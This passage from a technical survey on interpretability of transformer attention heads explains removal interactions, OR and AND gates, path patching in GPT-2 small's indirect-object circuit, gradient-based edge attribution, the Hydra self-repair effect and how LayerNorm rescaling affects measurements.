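Written in the same terms, the removal interaction is

$$I = v(A) + v(B) - v(AB) - v(\varnothing) = -G.$$

In an OR gate, adding either head alone gains 1 and adding both also gains 1, so the joint gain is less than the sum of the separate gains, 2. A joint gain below the sum means the heads are substitutes, but joint damage below the sum means both heads are needed. Aghilar and colleagues work with gains and call a negative $G$ redundancy and a positive $G$ synergy, so by their definition the OR gate is redundant and the AND gate is synergistic.

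People ordinarily call a part redundant if a system can lose it and still work, which is a reason to use "redundancy" to mean substitution. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects whether a sentence is in French. Replacing one word with an English word hardly affects the result, but replacing all of them does. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), which ranks attention heads by how synergistic or redundant they are, argues that damaging redundant parts should have little effect because their role is to provide robustness.

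If only negative interactions are called redundant, two heads that can each fully compensate for the other's removal cannot count as redundant. Removing either head alone does no damage, so the interaction equals the damage from removing both, which is negative only if removing both improves the score.

Biologists call the OR pattern "synthetic lethality". *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019), a study of a worm's neurons, describes this as an organism surviving the loss of either of two genes but not of both. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) calls the removal interaction "epistasis", another term from genetics. It reports that in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, removing two rows of feed-forward weights separately raised the loss by a total of 0.028, while removing them together raised it by 2.040, an interaction of 2.012.

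When the study suppressed the two rows only halfway, the interaction fell to 0.053. The OR gate built by Chen and colleagues behaves similarly. If both of its heads write 0.5 instead of 1, their sum is still 1, and the output does not change.

The substitution meaning suits removal experiments better. It also fits the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, since removing them together with the name-movers does much more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each group alone. The table shows how the two uses correspond.

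| Joint damage | $I$ | Gate, if both heads help | If "redundancy" means overlapping damage | If "redundancy" means substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the sum | Positive | OR | Synergy or coupling | Redundancy |
| Equal to the sum | Zero | ADDER | Independence | Independence |
| Below the sum | Negative | AND or chain | Redundancy | Synergy or joint necessity |

When a paper gives only the label for an interaction, readers can often tell what the label means from the damage done by removing each head alone. This damage is small when the heads can replace each other and large when both are needed.

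### Gates and complete circuits

Chen and colleagues use the gates to explain why published circuits often leave parts out. They treat a circuit as a set of edges, each carrying one component's output to another. A circuit is faithful if it can reproduce the model's output on its own, and complete if the model can't do the task without it.

Researchers can find the edges that matter by noising or denoising. Noising starts with a run on the normal prompt and replaces one edge's value with its value on an altered prompt. Denoising starts with a run on the altered prompt and restores one edge's value from the normal run. In an OR gate, noising one edge has no effect, because the other edge is enough to keep the gate on, but restoring one edge switches the gate back on. In an AND gate, noising either edge switches the gate off, but restoring only one does not switch it back on. Both methods detect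 the edges of an ADDER.

This is closely related to the removal interaction. In a gate with two inputs, noising A lowers the output by $d(A)$, and denoising A raises it by $d(A, B) - d(B)$. The second quantity minus the first is

$$d(A, B) - d(B) - d(A) = I(A, B).$$

An edge that has a larger effect in denoising than in noising belongs to an OR-like gate, and one that has a larger effect in noising belongs to an AND-like gate. When the gate has more than two inputs, the difference between the two effects measures that edge's interaction with all the other inputs together. It does not separate the individual interactions, but it avoids testing every pair.

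The smallest faithful circuit needs every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit needs only one edge of each AND gate, since removing one edge disables the gate, but every edge of each OR gate, since the gate keeps working until all its edges are removed. Both circuits need every ADDER edge.

Most search methods rely on noising, so they tend to miss OR edges. A greedy search, which deletes unimportant edges one after another, keeps only the last remaining OR edge, so which edge it keeps depends on the search order. Methods that use gradients estimate each edge's effect with all the other edges intact, so they miss the whole OR gate.

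Chen and colleagues search for edges by both noising and denoising. They label edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. The two searches have to return about the same number of edges, because if one returns many more, ADDER edges are mislabeled as AND or OR.

A check of the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small removed one or two edges into the same component, 30 times for each component. For AND edges, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR edge had little effect. For ADDER edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

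The test supports the AND label best. The way the edges were sorted partly explains why removing a single AND edge does damage and removing a single OR edge does not, but it doesn't explain why removing a second AND edge adds little damage. The ADDER result is harder to interpret because damage was measured in KL divergence, which can more than double when two equal additive effects are combined.

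The labels also fit what the heads do. Induction heads received AND edges from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, while S-inhibition heads received OR edges from several induction heads. In general, AND edges into a component came from heads with different functions, and OR edges came from heads with the same function.

Circuits from the combined search were more complete than circuits of the same size from noising alone and varied less across random seeds, but they were not noticeably more faithful. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to show their circuits are better, and they describe the contribution as mostly theoretical.

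### Interactions among three or more heads

An entry in the joint-removal matrix describes two heads while all the others are present. Removing a third head can change the entry, and can even reverse its sign. Here are three ways in which an output of 1 might depend on heads A, B and C:

| What the output needs | Damage from removing one | Two | Three | $I(A, B)$ with C present | $I(A, B)$ with C removed | Third-order interaction |
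|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Any two heads | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| All three heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

If any one of three heads, A, B and C, is enough to produce the output, the joint matrix has zeros for all three pairs, even though the heads are perfect substitutes. This is because removing any two leaves the third, which can still produce the output. If the output needs any two of the heads, A and B look like an OR gate while C is present, because C can pair with either of them. Once C is removed, the output needs both A and B, so they become an AND gate.

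The last column is the amount by which removing C changes the interaction between A and B. Written out in damages, it is

$$\begin{aligned}
I(A, B, C) = {}& d(A, B, C) - d(A, B) - d(A, C) - d(B, C)\\
&+ d(A) + d(B) + d(C).
\end{aligned}$$

The formula is symmetric, so it does not matter which of the three heads plays the part of C. It follows the principle of inclusion and exclusion. Starting from the damage of removing all three, it subtracts the damages for pairs and adds back the damages for single heads. For a set $S$ of any size, the interaction is

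$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, d(T), \qquad d(\varnothing) = 0,$$

where $T$ runs over all the subsets of $S$, and $|S|$ and $|T|$ are the numbers of heads in each. With two heads, this is the usual pair formula. Conversely, the damage from removing a set of heads is the sum of the interactions of all its subsets, counting a single head's interaction as its damage.

The rule for reading the sign applies only to pairs. With three inputs, the OR gate and the AND gate both have a third-order interaction of +1. For $n$ inputs, the interaction of order $n$ is always +1 for an OR gate, while for an AND gate it is −1 when $n$ is even and +1 when $n$ is odd. Distinguishing the gates requires the lower-order interactions as well.

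Ratios of joint to summed effects can also be misleading when three or more components are removed together. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed learned features, rather than heads, from a model of single cells. For features in the same biological pathway, the combined effect averaged 0.75 of the sum of the individual effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples. The paper concludes that redundancy deepens with a third feature.

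A rough calculation gives a different picture. If each feature had an effect of 1 by itself, a pair would have an effect of $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$ and a triple $0.594 \times 3 = 1.78$. The third-order interaction would then be

$$1.78 - 3 \times 1.5 + 3 \times 1 = 0.28.$$

With only pairwise interactions, the triple's effect would be 1.5, half the sum. The ratio falls from pairs to triples, but by less than it would with pairwise interactions alone.

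Measuring every higher-order interaction is rarely practical. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, and the number of subsets doubles with each head added to a study. Gong and colleagues describe a pairwise matrix as only the second-order part of the full set of interactions.

### The parity example

Aghilar and colleagues constructed a case in which a pair score can miss an interaction or assign it to the wrong components. The case has three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Removing an input means replacing it with a random bit. Removing any one input makes the output average 1/2, whatever the other two are.

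If all three inputs start out removed, restoring one or two leaves the average output at 1/2. Restoring the last one moves the output to its correct value of 0 or 1. When interactions are computed from these gains, every single-input and pair interaction is therefore zero, and the triple has an interaction of +1/2 when the parity is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0.

They apply two families of pair scores, both derived from the Shapley value, a method in game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. One family includes the Shapley–Taylor index. If it is computed up to the third order, the triple has its own term, and the score for each pair is zero. The other family includes the Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's interaction over every combination of other inputs that may be present. Here the interaction is ±1/2 with the third input present and 0 without it, and both cases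 have equal weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\pm\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \pm\tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The only interaction is among all three inputs, but the zeros make it look as if no inputs interact, and the quarters make it look as if there are three weak interactions between pairs.

A joint-removal matrix has a similar limitation. Damage, measured as the rise in expected squared error, is 1/2 whether one, two or all three inputs are removed, so each pair has an interaction of −1/2. These are half the values for a three-input AND gate. The negative sign correctly reflects that the output needs every input, but the matrix does not show that the three pairwise interactions are parts of a single effect.

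If the pair score is computed from the raw output instead of the error, its sign depends on whether the parity is 0 or 1, so averaging over many inputs gives zero. MacLeod and colleagues make a related point about parity with two inputs, where changing one input from 0 to 1 raises the output if the other is 0 and lowers it if the other is 1. An average near zero could therefore mean that components never interact, or that they interact in opposite ways on different prompts.

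The theorem is an exact result for this minimal example, and Aghilar and colleagues say it is "not a universal impossibility statement". They expect the same failure in systems that have interactions of third order or higher and no lower-order effects, but say that other systems need their own analysis. The IOI circuit is one of those other systems, because several of its heads matter individually. The theorem proves that pair scores can fail, but it does not show that they often fail in language models.

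Their alternative, which they also try on ten IOI heads, gives each component three numbers instead of one. They calculate the gain from adding the component to every possible combination of the other components. Uniqueness is the smallest gain, redundancy is the gain from adding the component alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain from adding it alone. In that order, a head in a two-input OR gate scores (0, 1, 0), one in an AND gate scores (0, 0, 1), and each parity input scores (0, 0, 1/2).

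These profiles distinguish substitutes from components that work only together, but they do not identify a component's partners. For example, a parity input has the same profile as a head in a two-input AND gate with an output of 1/2. Aghilar and colleagues also define synergy for pairs, as the largest positive interaction in any context. In the parity example, this synergy would be 1/2 for all three pairs, so identifying the triple would still require the third-order interaction.

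## Direct dependence and changes relayed through other components

Removing head $i$ can change head $j$'s output in three ways, which can occur together, so a non-zero entry in the response matrix does not prove that $j$ reads what $i$ wrote. In a direct dependence, $j$ reads $i$'s contribution to the residual stream. In a cascade, a head or MLP between the two reads $i$'s contribution, so its own output changes when $i$ is removed, and $j$ reads that output. In rescaling, the removal changes the factor by which a normalisation step divides the stream, so $j$ receives its whole input at a slightly different scale.

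### Testing for a direct link

Head $j$ reads the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Let $x$ be this sum in the intact run, $\sigma$ the divisor of the normalisation step before $j$, and $g_j$ what the head computes from the normalised stream. Say that the removal changes $i$'s output by $\delta_i$, the output of each component $k$ between the two heads by $\delta_k$, and the divisor to $\sigma'$. The full response is then

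$$\Delta_{ij} = g_j\!\left(\frac{x + \delta_i + \sum_k \delta_k}{\sigma'}\right) - g_j\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right).$$

The direct response keeps only the change in $i$:

$$\Delta_{ij}^{\text{direct}} = g_j\!\left(\frac{x + \delta_i}{\sigma}\right) - g_j\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right).$$

To measure direct dependence, a researcher alters head $i$'s contribution to head $j$'s input, freezes the normalization divisor and everything between the two heads, and recomputes $j$'s output. If the output changes, $j$ depends directly on $i$. Subtracting this direct response from the full response leaves the combined effect of relayed changes and rescaling, plus any effect that arises only when several inputs change together.

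Frozen components do not respond, so one run per head $i$ gives the direct responses of all later heads. A matrix of direct responses for GPT-2 small therefore takes about as many runs as the ordinary response matrix.

The same split works for a head's effect on the model's output. To find the relayed part, Gould and colleagues replaced the head's output, let later components respond, and swapped the original output back into the final residual stream. They applied this to a head in Pythia-1.4B that increments items in a sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". Incrementing accounted for 38% of the prediction error that the head removes directly, but 6.5% of what it removes through later components. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't show whether the direct or relayed effect is larger.

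### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found most of the IOI circuit with a version of this test called path patching. It needs a sending head, a receiver and two prompts. The receiver is either the final residual stream or the query, key or value of a later head. For IOI, the second prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. The procedure has five steps:

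1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Give the sending head its output from the second prompt, and freeze every other head at its output from the original prompt.
3. Run the model on the original prompt with these settings, letting the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
4. Record what the receiver would compute in this run, such as a name-mover's query.
5. Run the original prompt again with the sending head intact, insert the recorded value into the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

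The change in the IOI margin in the last run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, measures how much the task depends on that connection. Step 4 alone would give a direct response, which can be large without affecting the answer, so step 5 expresses it in units of the margin.

Path patching excludes only the cascades that pass through other heads. The MLPs recompute in step 3, so a head that reaches the receiver through an MLP counts as a direct sender. Wang and colleagues intended this, since they define a direct path as one that may pass through MLPs but not through other heads. The normalisation steps also recompute, so some of the effect could come from rescaling. To establish that one head reads another's output directly, a researcher has to freeze the MLPs and the normalisation divisors too.

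Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, with the final residual stream as the receiver, lowered the margin sharply, and they called these heads name-movers. They then looked for earlier heads that the name-movers depend on. The name-movers' value matrices seemed simply to copy names, and their keys at "Mary" probably held little about the task, because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before the repeated name. The researchers therefore focused on the query at the last word, which determines where the name-movers attend.

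When Wang and colleagues patched earlier heads into the name-movers' queries one at a time, four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) caused a significant drop in the margin. Patching all four at once made the name-movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four are called S-inhibition heads because they suppress attention to the subject of the second clause. The evidence for the query route is good, but Wang and colleagues set aside the name-movers' key and value routes by argument instead of testing them the same way.

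### Separate tests for queries, keys and values

Testing a head's query, key and value separately shows whether a sender affects where the head attends or what it copies, and it can also identify senders that any one test would miss. Here are the results of the path patches further back in the IOI circuit:

| Receiving heads | Input | Sending heads |
|---|---|---|
| Name-movers | Query at the last word | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
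| S-inhibition | Value at the second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | Key at the second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9; also 0.1 and 3.0, with the opposite effect |
| S-inhibition | Query | None with a significant effect |
| Induction | Key just after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Induction | Query at the second "John" | None with a significant effect |

Three of the 26 heads in the circuit (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) appeared only in the test of the S-inhibition heads' keys. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help through the S-inhibition heads' values but hurt through their keys. A test that patched all the inputs together would have measured only the net effect.

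The S-inhibition heads' output is also consistent with the value route. It contains the position of the first "John", although these heads attend mainly to the second, so other heads must have brought the position information to the second "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which that position was different. This reduced the margin by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Because the check replaced the heads' whole outputs, it supports the duplicate-token and induction heads as the origin of the position signal but does not isolate one path.

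There is also a way to trace the query and key routes without a second prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the fact that a head's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the stream at two positions:

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s,$$

where $d$ is the position that attends, $s$ the position it attends to, and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Because $x_d$ is a sum of component outputs, the score splits exactly into one term per earlier component, and each component's term splits further by the direction in which it writes. The method, ACC++, removes the most influential terms one after another until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then does the same for $x_s$.

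ACC++ removes terms until a head's attention fails, and keeps everything else as it was in the original run. This lets it trace links into the head's attention without including changes relayed through other components. Because it keeps removing terms until the attention fails, it should find both of two heads when either could sustain the attention alone, whereas patching them one at a time could miss both. However, ACC++ explains only where a head attends, not what it copies.

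The method gives different circuits for different sentences when applied to single prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depend strongly on the order of the two names, while in Pythia-160M they depend more on small changes of wording. Averaging a direct-response matrix over IOI sentences could therefore combine several mechanisms.

### Keeping the attention patterns fixed

Zeroing a head while keeping every attention pattern fixed, as in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, isolates the value route. This is possible because separate matrices determine a head's attention pattern and what it copies, so a run can combine old patterns with new values. If $A_{ts}$ is head $j$'s original attention from position $t$ to position $s$, its response at $t$ is

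$$W_O \sum_s A_{ts}\,(v'_s - v_s),$$

where $v_s$ and $v'_s$ are its values before and after the removal. Subtracting this from the full response gives the part that depends on changes in attention.

With attention patterns fixed, each head is a linear function of the residual stream. In a model with no MLPs, the logits are then a sum of terms, one for each path from the input through some sequence of heads. Zeroing a head subtracts every term whose path includes it, apart from an overall rescaling by LayerNorm. Some paths pass through several heads, since one head can copy what another copied earlier. Measuring only the direct value link between two heads therefore also requires freezing the outputs of the heads in between.

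The paper used this method to measure how much each head contributes to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The conclusion is weaker for models with MLPs, because these models are not linear even when their attention patterns are fixed. Zeroing a head might shift the input of an MLP's neurons enough to stop them from working properly, even if the head had no real role. Or an MLP might rely on information from two heads but work reasonably well with only one.

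A head that only directs another head's attention will look unimportant when it is removed with attention patterns held fixed. Previous-token heads help induction heads attend to the right position by contributing to the induction heads' keys, but with the patterns fixed, the induction heads attend there anyway. S-inhibition heads should be almost as hard to detect, because they act mainly on the name-movers' queries. The difference between the effects of ordinary and pattern-preserving removal is therefore often more informative than the pattern-preserving result alone.

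### The linear case

If every component responded linearly, one could calculate the direct dependences from the response matrix without freezing anything. Mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that splits an effect into direct and indirect parts, was also first developed for linear models, according to *Causal mediation analysis in presence of multiple mediators uncausally related* (2018).

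Suppose that each component outputs a single number, and let $D_{ij}$ be the direct change in $j$'s output when $i$'s output rises by 1. A change in $i$ also reaches $j$ through every chain of components between them, and the strength of a chain is the product of its links. The matrix $D^2$ adds up the chains with one component in between, $D^3$ those with two, and so on. The total response is

$$T = D + D^2 + D^3 + \dots = (1 - D)^{-1} - 1,$$

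where 1 is the identity matrix. The series ends because each component affects only later ones. To get $T$ from removal data, divide each row of the response matrix by the change in the removed component's own output.

Let A, B and C be three components in successive layers. Raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5, and raising B by 1 raises C by 0.4. C does not read A. The total response of C to A is still

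$$0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2,$$

so the response matrix has an entry for a link that does not exist. Now suppose that C does read A, with a strength of −0.2. The direct link and the cascade cancel, and the entry is zero even though C depends directly on A:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & -0.2\\ 0 & 0 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

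Rearranging the formula for $T$ gives

$$D = 1 - (1 + T)^{-1},$$

and in this example

$$(1 + T)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & 0.2\\ 0 & 1 & -0.4\\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting this from the identity matrix recovers $D$, including the hidden −0.2. With three components, the calculation for A and C is $T_{AC} - T_{AB}T_{BC}$, the total response minus the part that B relays. It gives −0.2 when the direct link exists and 0 when it does not.

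The matrix has to include every component that might relay a change. If B were an MLP and the matrix covered only attention heads, the cascade of 0.2 would appear as a direct link from A to C after the inversion. Path patching has the same ambiguity because it lets the MLPs recompute.

### Why inversion fails in a real model

Heads output vectors, so each direct dependence is a matrix that maps changes in one vector to changes in another. Replacing the matrix with a single number can create false links. Suppose removing A changes only the second coordinate of B's output, while C reads only the first. The sizes of the responses might still be 0.5 for A to B and 0.4 for B to C. The response of C to A is zero, so inversion gives $0 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = -0.2$ for the direct link from A to C, even though no such link exists. Full matrices would avoid this error, but removing A on one text shows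 how B responds to only one change in A, which is not enough to determine the matrix.

Softmax attention causes a more basic problem, because the effect of one head depends on which others are present. Suppose that a later head chooses between two positions, and A and B each add 2 to the score of the first position relative to the second. The later head's attention to the first position is:

| Heads present | Score difference | Attention to the first position |
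|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.98 |
| One of them | 2 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing B lowers the attention by 0.10 when A is present and by 0.38 when A has been removed, so no single number $D$ describes B's influence. A similar problem arises when one head affects where a later head attends and another affects the value at that position, because the later head multiplies attention by value.

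Normalisation also makes each component's effect depend on the others. The linear formula can describe how a model responds to very small changes around one particular run, but removing a head is usually not a small change.

### Estimating every connection from gradients

Path patching takes a separate final run for each combination of sender and receiver. In GPT-2 small, that means 28,512 connections between heads if one tests queries, keys and values separately. Edge attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. For a connection from component $i$ to component $j$, the estimated change in the output score $y$ is

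$$(\tilde h_i - h_i)^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j},$$

where $h_i$ and $\tilde h_i$ are $i$'s outputs on the original and altered prompts, and the gradient says how the score would respond to a tiny change in $j$'s input. Two forward runs provide the outputs, and one backward run provides the gradients for every connection.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at the same rate throughout the replacement. In the softmax example, attention falls by about 0.018 for each unit of score near the intact value. The estimated drop from removing A would therefore be 0.035, but the real drop is 0.10. The estimates for A and B add up to 0.07, but the real drop from removing both is 0.48. A connection into a saturated component can therefore look unimportant. EAP-IG, a later variant, reduces this error by averaging gradients over several points between the two prompts, but it takes more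 runs.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object that first-order estimates discard interactions. They compared their method, JuntaLearner, which searches over sets of heads, with EAP-IG on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. JuntaLearner was better at finding heads whose removal damages a task, and heads whose removal damages that task more than other tasks. The comparison tests how well each method ranks heads, so it does not give the error in the estimate for any single connection.

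Franco and colleagues provide some evidence of errors in the other direction. They found that the linear stand-in for softmax in an earlier version of their method added spurious components. The new version reduced the average IOI circuit from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. It also defined the candidate connections more narrowly, so the linear stand-in may explain only part of the excess.

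### The Hydra effect study

McGrath and colleagues made one of the first systematic measurements of how later layers of a language model respond when an earlier layer is removed. They ran 1,209 factual prompts through a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, removing each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn. For each removal, they measured how the direct effect of every later layer on the logit of the model's top answer changed. These measurements amount to a response matrix for layers along the answer direction.

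In the detailed examples, removing an attention layer such as layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLPs had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the removal. Across all prompts, the size of the response tracked the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, with 92% of the variance explained. In the middle layers, the combined response made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers did more of the compensating after early removals, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs.

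The study describes two patterns that could produce this compensation. In erasure, a later component cancels what an earlier one wrote. In self-repair, it writes nothing while the earlier component works and takes over when that component is gone. If the earlier component normally writes 1, the numbers are:

| Pattern | Later component, intact | Later component, after removal | Its response | Total before | Total after |
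|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

The response is +1 in both cases, so they look the same in a response matrix. Telling them apart requires also knowing what the later component contributed in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues had this information, so they could attribute part of the compensation to attention layers taking over and part to MLPs erasing less.

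McGrath and colleagues concluded that the layers are "relatively loosely coupled", meaning that removing one affects only a few later ones. Their evidence shows only that few later layers change their direct contribution to one logit. A layer could change a great deal in other directions without affecting this measure. They also point out that layer 20 might be replacing other information that the removed layer would have supplied, which could keep the layers after it from changing. They suggest removing several layers together to test this.

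The experiment also let everything after the removed layer recompute, so its results do not show whether layer 20 responded directly to the change in layer 18's output or to changes in the layers between them. A direct-response matrix would separate these possibilities, and a version for individual heads would show whether a few heads account for most of the response. McGrath and colleagues left the study of single heads to later research.

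### Objections to freezing

A frozen run combines activations that would never occur together, although each one does occur on some sentence. When Wang and colleagues patch an S-inhibition head into a name-mover's query, the name-mover receives one signal from a sentence with three different names, while the other heads still carry information about Mary and John. The name-mover might therefore respond in a way it never does in normal use.

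Freezing and ordinary removal both insert an output that does not match the rest of the model, but ordinary removal also lets every later component respond to the mismatch. In a frozen run, if the MLPs and divisors are frozen too, the receiving head's input differs from normal only in what the sending head contributed. Freezing therefore does not necessarily push the receiver further from its usual inputs than ordinary removal does. However, it tests what the head would do with a particular input, which may not be what happens when the whole model responds.

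The objection that effects through different routes interact is harder to answer. Suppose heads A and B both send a 1 to an OR gate, C, but B does so only because it reads A's output. Removing just one head's contribution to C leaves C's output at 1. Removing A in the ordinary way takes away both contributions, and C's output falls to 0. A's direct route to C and its route through B each look unimportant when tested separately, although together they carry the whole effect.

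*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* explains why such interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer. The residual stream carries information around every component, and later nonlinear steps combine that information with what the component wrote. The difference between the effects of noising and denoising measures the interaction, as it does for the edges of a gate. For name-mover 9.9, noising lowers the IOI margin by 0.294, while denoising raises it by 2.575. The difference of 2.281 is the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it.

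Whole groups of heads show the same dependence. Replacing the outputs of all the heads outside the IOI circuit lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the researchers have also replaced the circuit's outputs. A frozen run holds the other heads in one state, usually the one from the original prompt. If the measured interaction depends on which state is chosen, it describes the two heads in that context and is not a fixed property of them.

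The paper also proves a limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert\, \lVert \delta_B \rVert\, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is how far everything that bypasses the component moves, and the last factor measures the curvature of the later computation. Using similar prompts makes the first two factors small. When the altered prompt swaps the two names, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by noising and by denoising have a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation is 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it is 0.15.

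But similar prompts can also hide part of the circuit. Under the name swap, ranking heads by noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. With three unrelated names, the same method ranks induction head 5.5 second. Using unrelated names reveals these heads but also makes the interactions large, so a researcher cannot simply choose the prompts with the least interaction. The paper recommends measuring interactions and using them as information about what the heads do.

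*Slaying the Hydra*, a later paper with the same lead author, still freezes heads but averages over many frozen states instead of relying on one. Each run replaces the outputs of a set of heads, freezes a random selection of later heads at their normal values, and lets the rest respond. Freezing no later heads gives the total effect. Freezing all of them only approximates the direct effect, because changes can still pass through MLPs and normalisation.

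On the IOI task, the name-movers score 0.14 and their backups 0.74 when nothing is frozen, because the backups compensate when the name-movers are removed. With the averaging, the name-movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which better reflects which heads contribute most to the task in the intact model. The averaging does not identify which heads read from which others. The benefit of freezing varied between models and was largest in Qwen3.

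An experiment without freezing supports the main chain that path patching found. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also measured joint-removal interactions between the four S-inhibition heads and the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads. All 36 were negative, as expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on the earlier ones. The values range from −0.004 to −0.503, so some pairs barely interact. A negative interaction could also come from a longer chain, so the result supports the dependence between the groups but not every direct link between individual heads.

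## Changes that come only from normalisation

Removing a head can change the divisor in every later normalisation step, and so rescale the outputs of heads that have no connection with the removed one. GPT-2 small has 25 normalisation steps, two in each of its 12 layers and one before the logits. Each step computes a separate divisor at every token position. Dividing by it is the only part of LayerNorm that Elhage and colleagues could not fold into the neighbouring weights.

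### Which entries each step can affect

The final normalisation comes after all the heads, so it changes only how much each head's output contributes to the logits, not the output itself. The other 24 normalisation steps each come before an attention layer or an MLP and rescale its input.

| Entry | Final normalisation | Earlier normalisation steps |
|---|---|---|
| Response of a head in the same layer | No effect | No effect |
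| Response of a head in a later layer | No effect | Can change it |
| Interaction between any two heads | Can change it | Can change it, if a later head or MLP reads the stream |

The final normalisation can still affect a response matrix through the choice of units. If a researcher measures responses along the answer direction and converts each run's outputs to logits with that run's own divisor, every head's contribution changes by the same factor, even in layers before the removed head. Gong and colleagues compute direct effects this way, so the rise in the backup name-movers' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 includes some rescaling. If the divisor fell by 5%, for example, the second figure would be 1.60 at the original scale, and the response would be 1.03 instead of 1.11. Using the intact run's divisor throughout avoids this rescaling.

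The earlier normalisation steps change what heads write. If a removal multiplies a later head's input by 1.02 at every position, the head's values grow by 2% and its attention scores by 4%, ignoring constant terms. The scores grow more because each is a product of a query and a key. If its attention stayed the same, the head would write its usual vector, 2% longer. The response matrix would show a relative size of 0.02 and a cosine of 1, close to the cosine for a backup head that writes more of its usual output. The larger scores also sharpen attention slightly. A score difference of 2 between two positions becomes 2.08, which raises attention to the higher-scoring one from 0.881 to 0.889.

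The sign of the response can help to rule out rescaling. A smaller divisor tends to enlarge every contribution, so a head that lowers the answer's logit should lower it further. But when the name-movers in the IOI circuit are removed, the negative name-movers attend less to the correct name and lower its logit less, so something other than a smaller divisor must explain their response.

To measure the rescaling part of an entry, one can freeze everything between the two heads and compute the later head's output twice, once with the new divisor and once with the old. In the notation used earlier for direct dependence, the difference is

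$$g_j\!\left(\frac{x + \delta_i}{\sigma'}\right) - g_j\!\left(\frac{x + \delta_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma'$ is the scale of $x + \delta_i$. This takes one more run for each removed head.

### How the final divisor changes a logit

Rushing and Nanda derived a formula for the effect of the final normalisation. Let $x$ be the final residual stream, $S$ its scale and $L$ the vector that converts the rescaled stream into one token's logit, so that the logit is $L \cdot x / S$. Removing a head changes its output by $\delta$, and no other component responds. The stream becomes $x + \delta$, with a new scale $S'$. Measured at the original scale, the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta \text{DE} = L \cdot \delta / S$. The new logit is therefore

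$$\frac{L \cdot (x + \delta)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta \text{DE}\right),$$

and subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}.$$

The first term rescales the logit that was already there. The second is the expected loss, also rescaled. If the removal shrinks the stream, $S/S'$ is above 1, and for a positive logit the first term makes up some of the loss. Self-repair, the change in the logit minus the change in direct effect, comes to

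$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta \text{DE}\right),$$

so the amount depends on how much of the logit is left to amplify.

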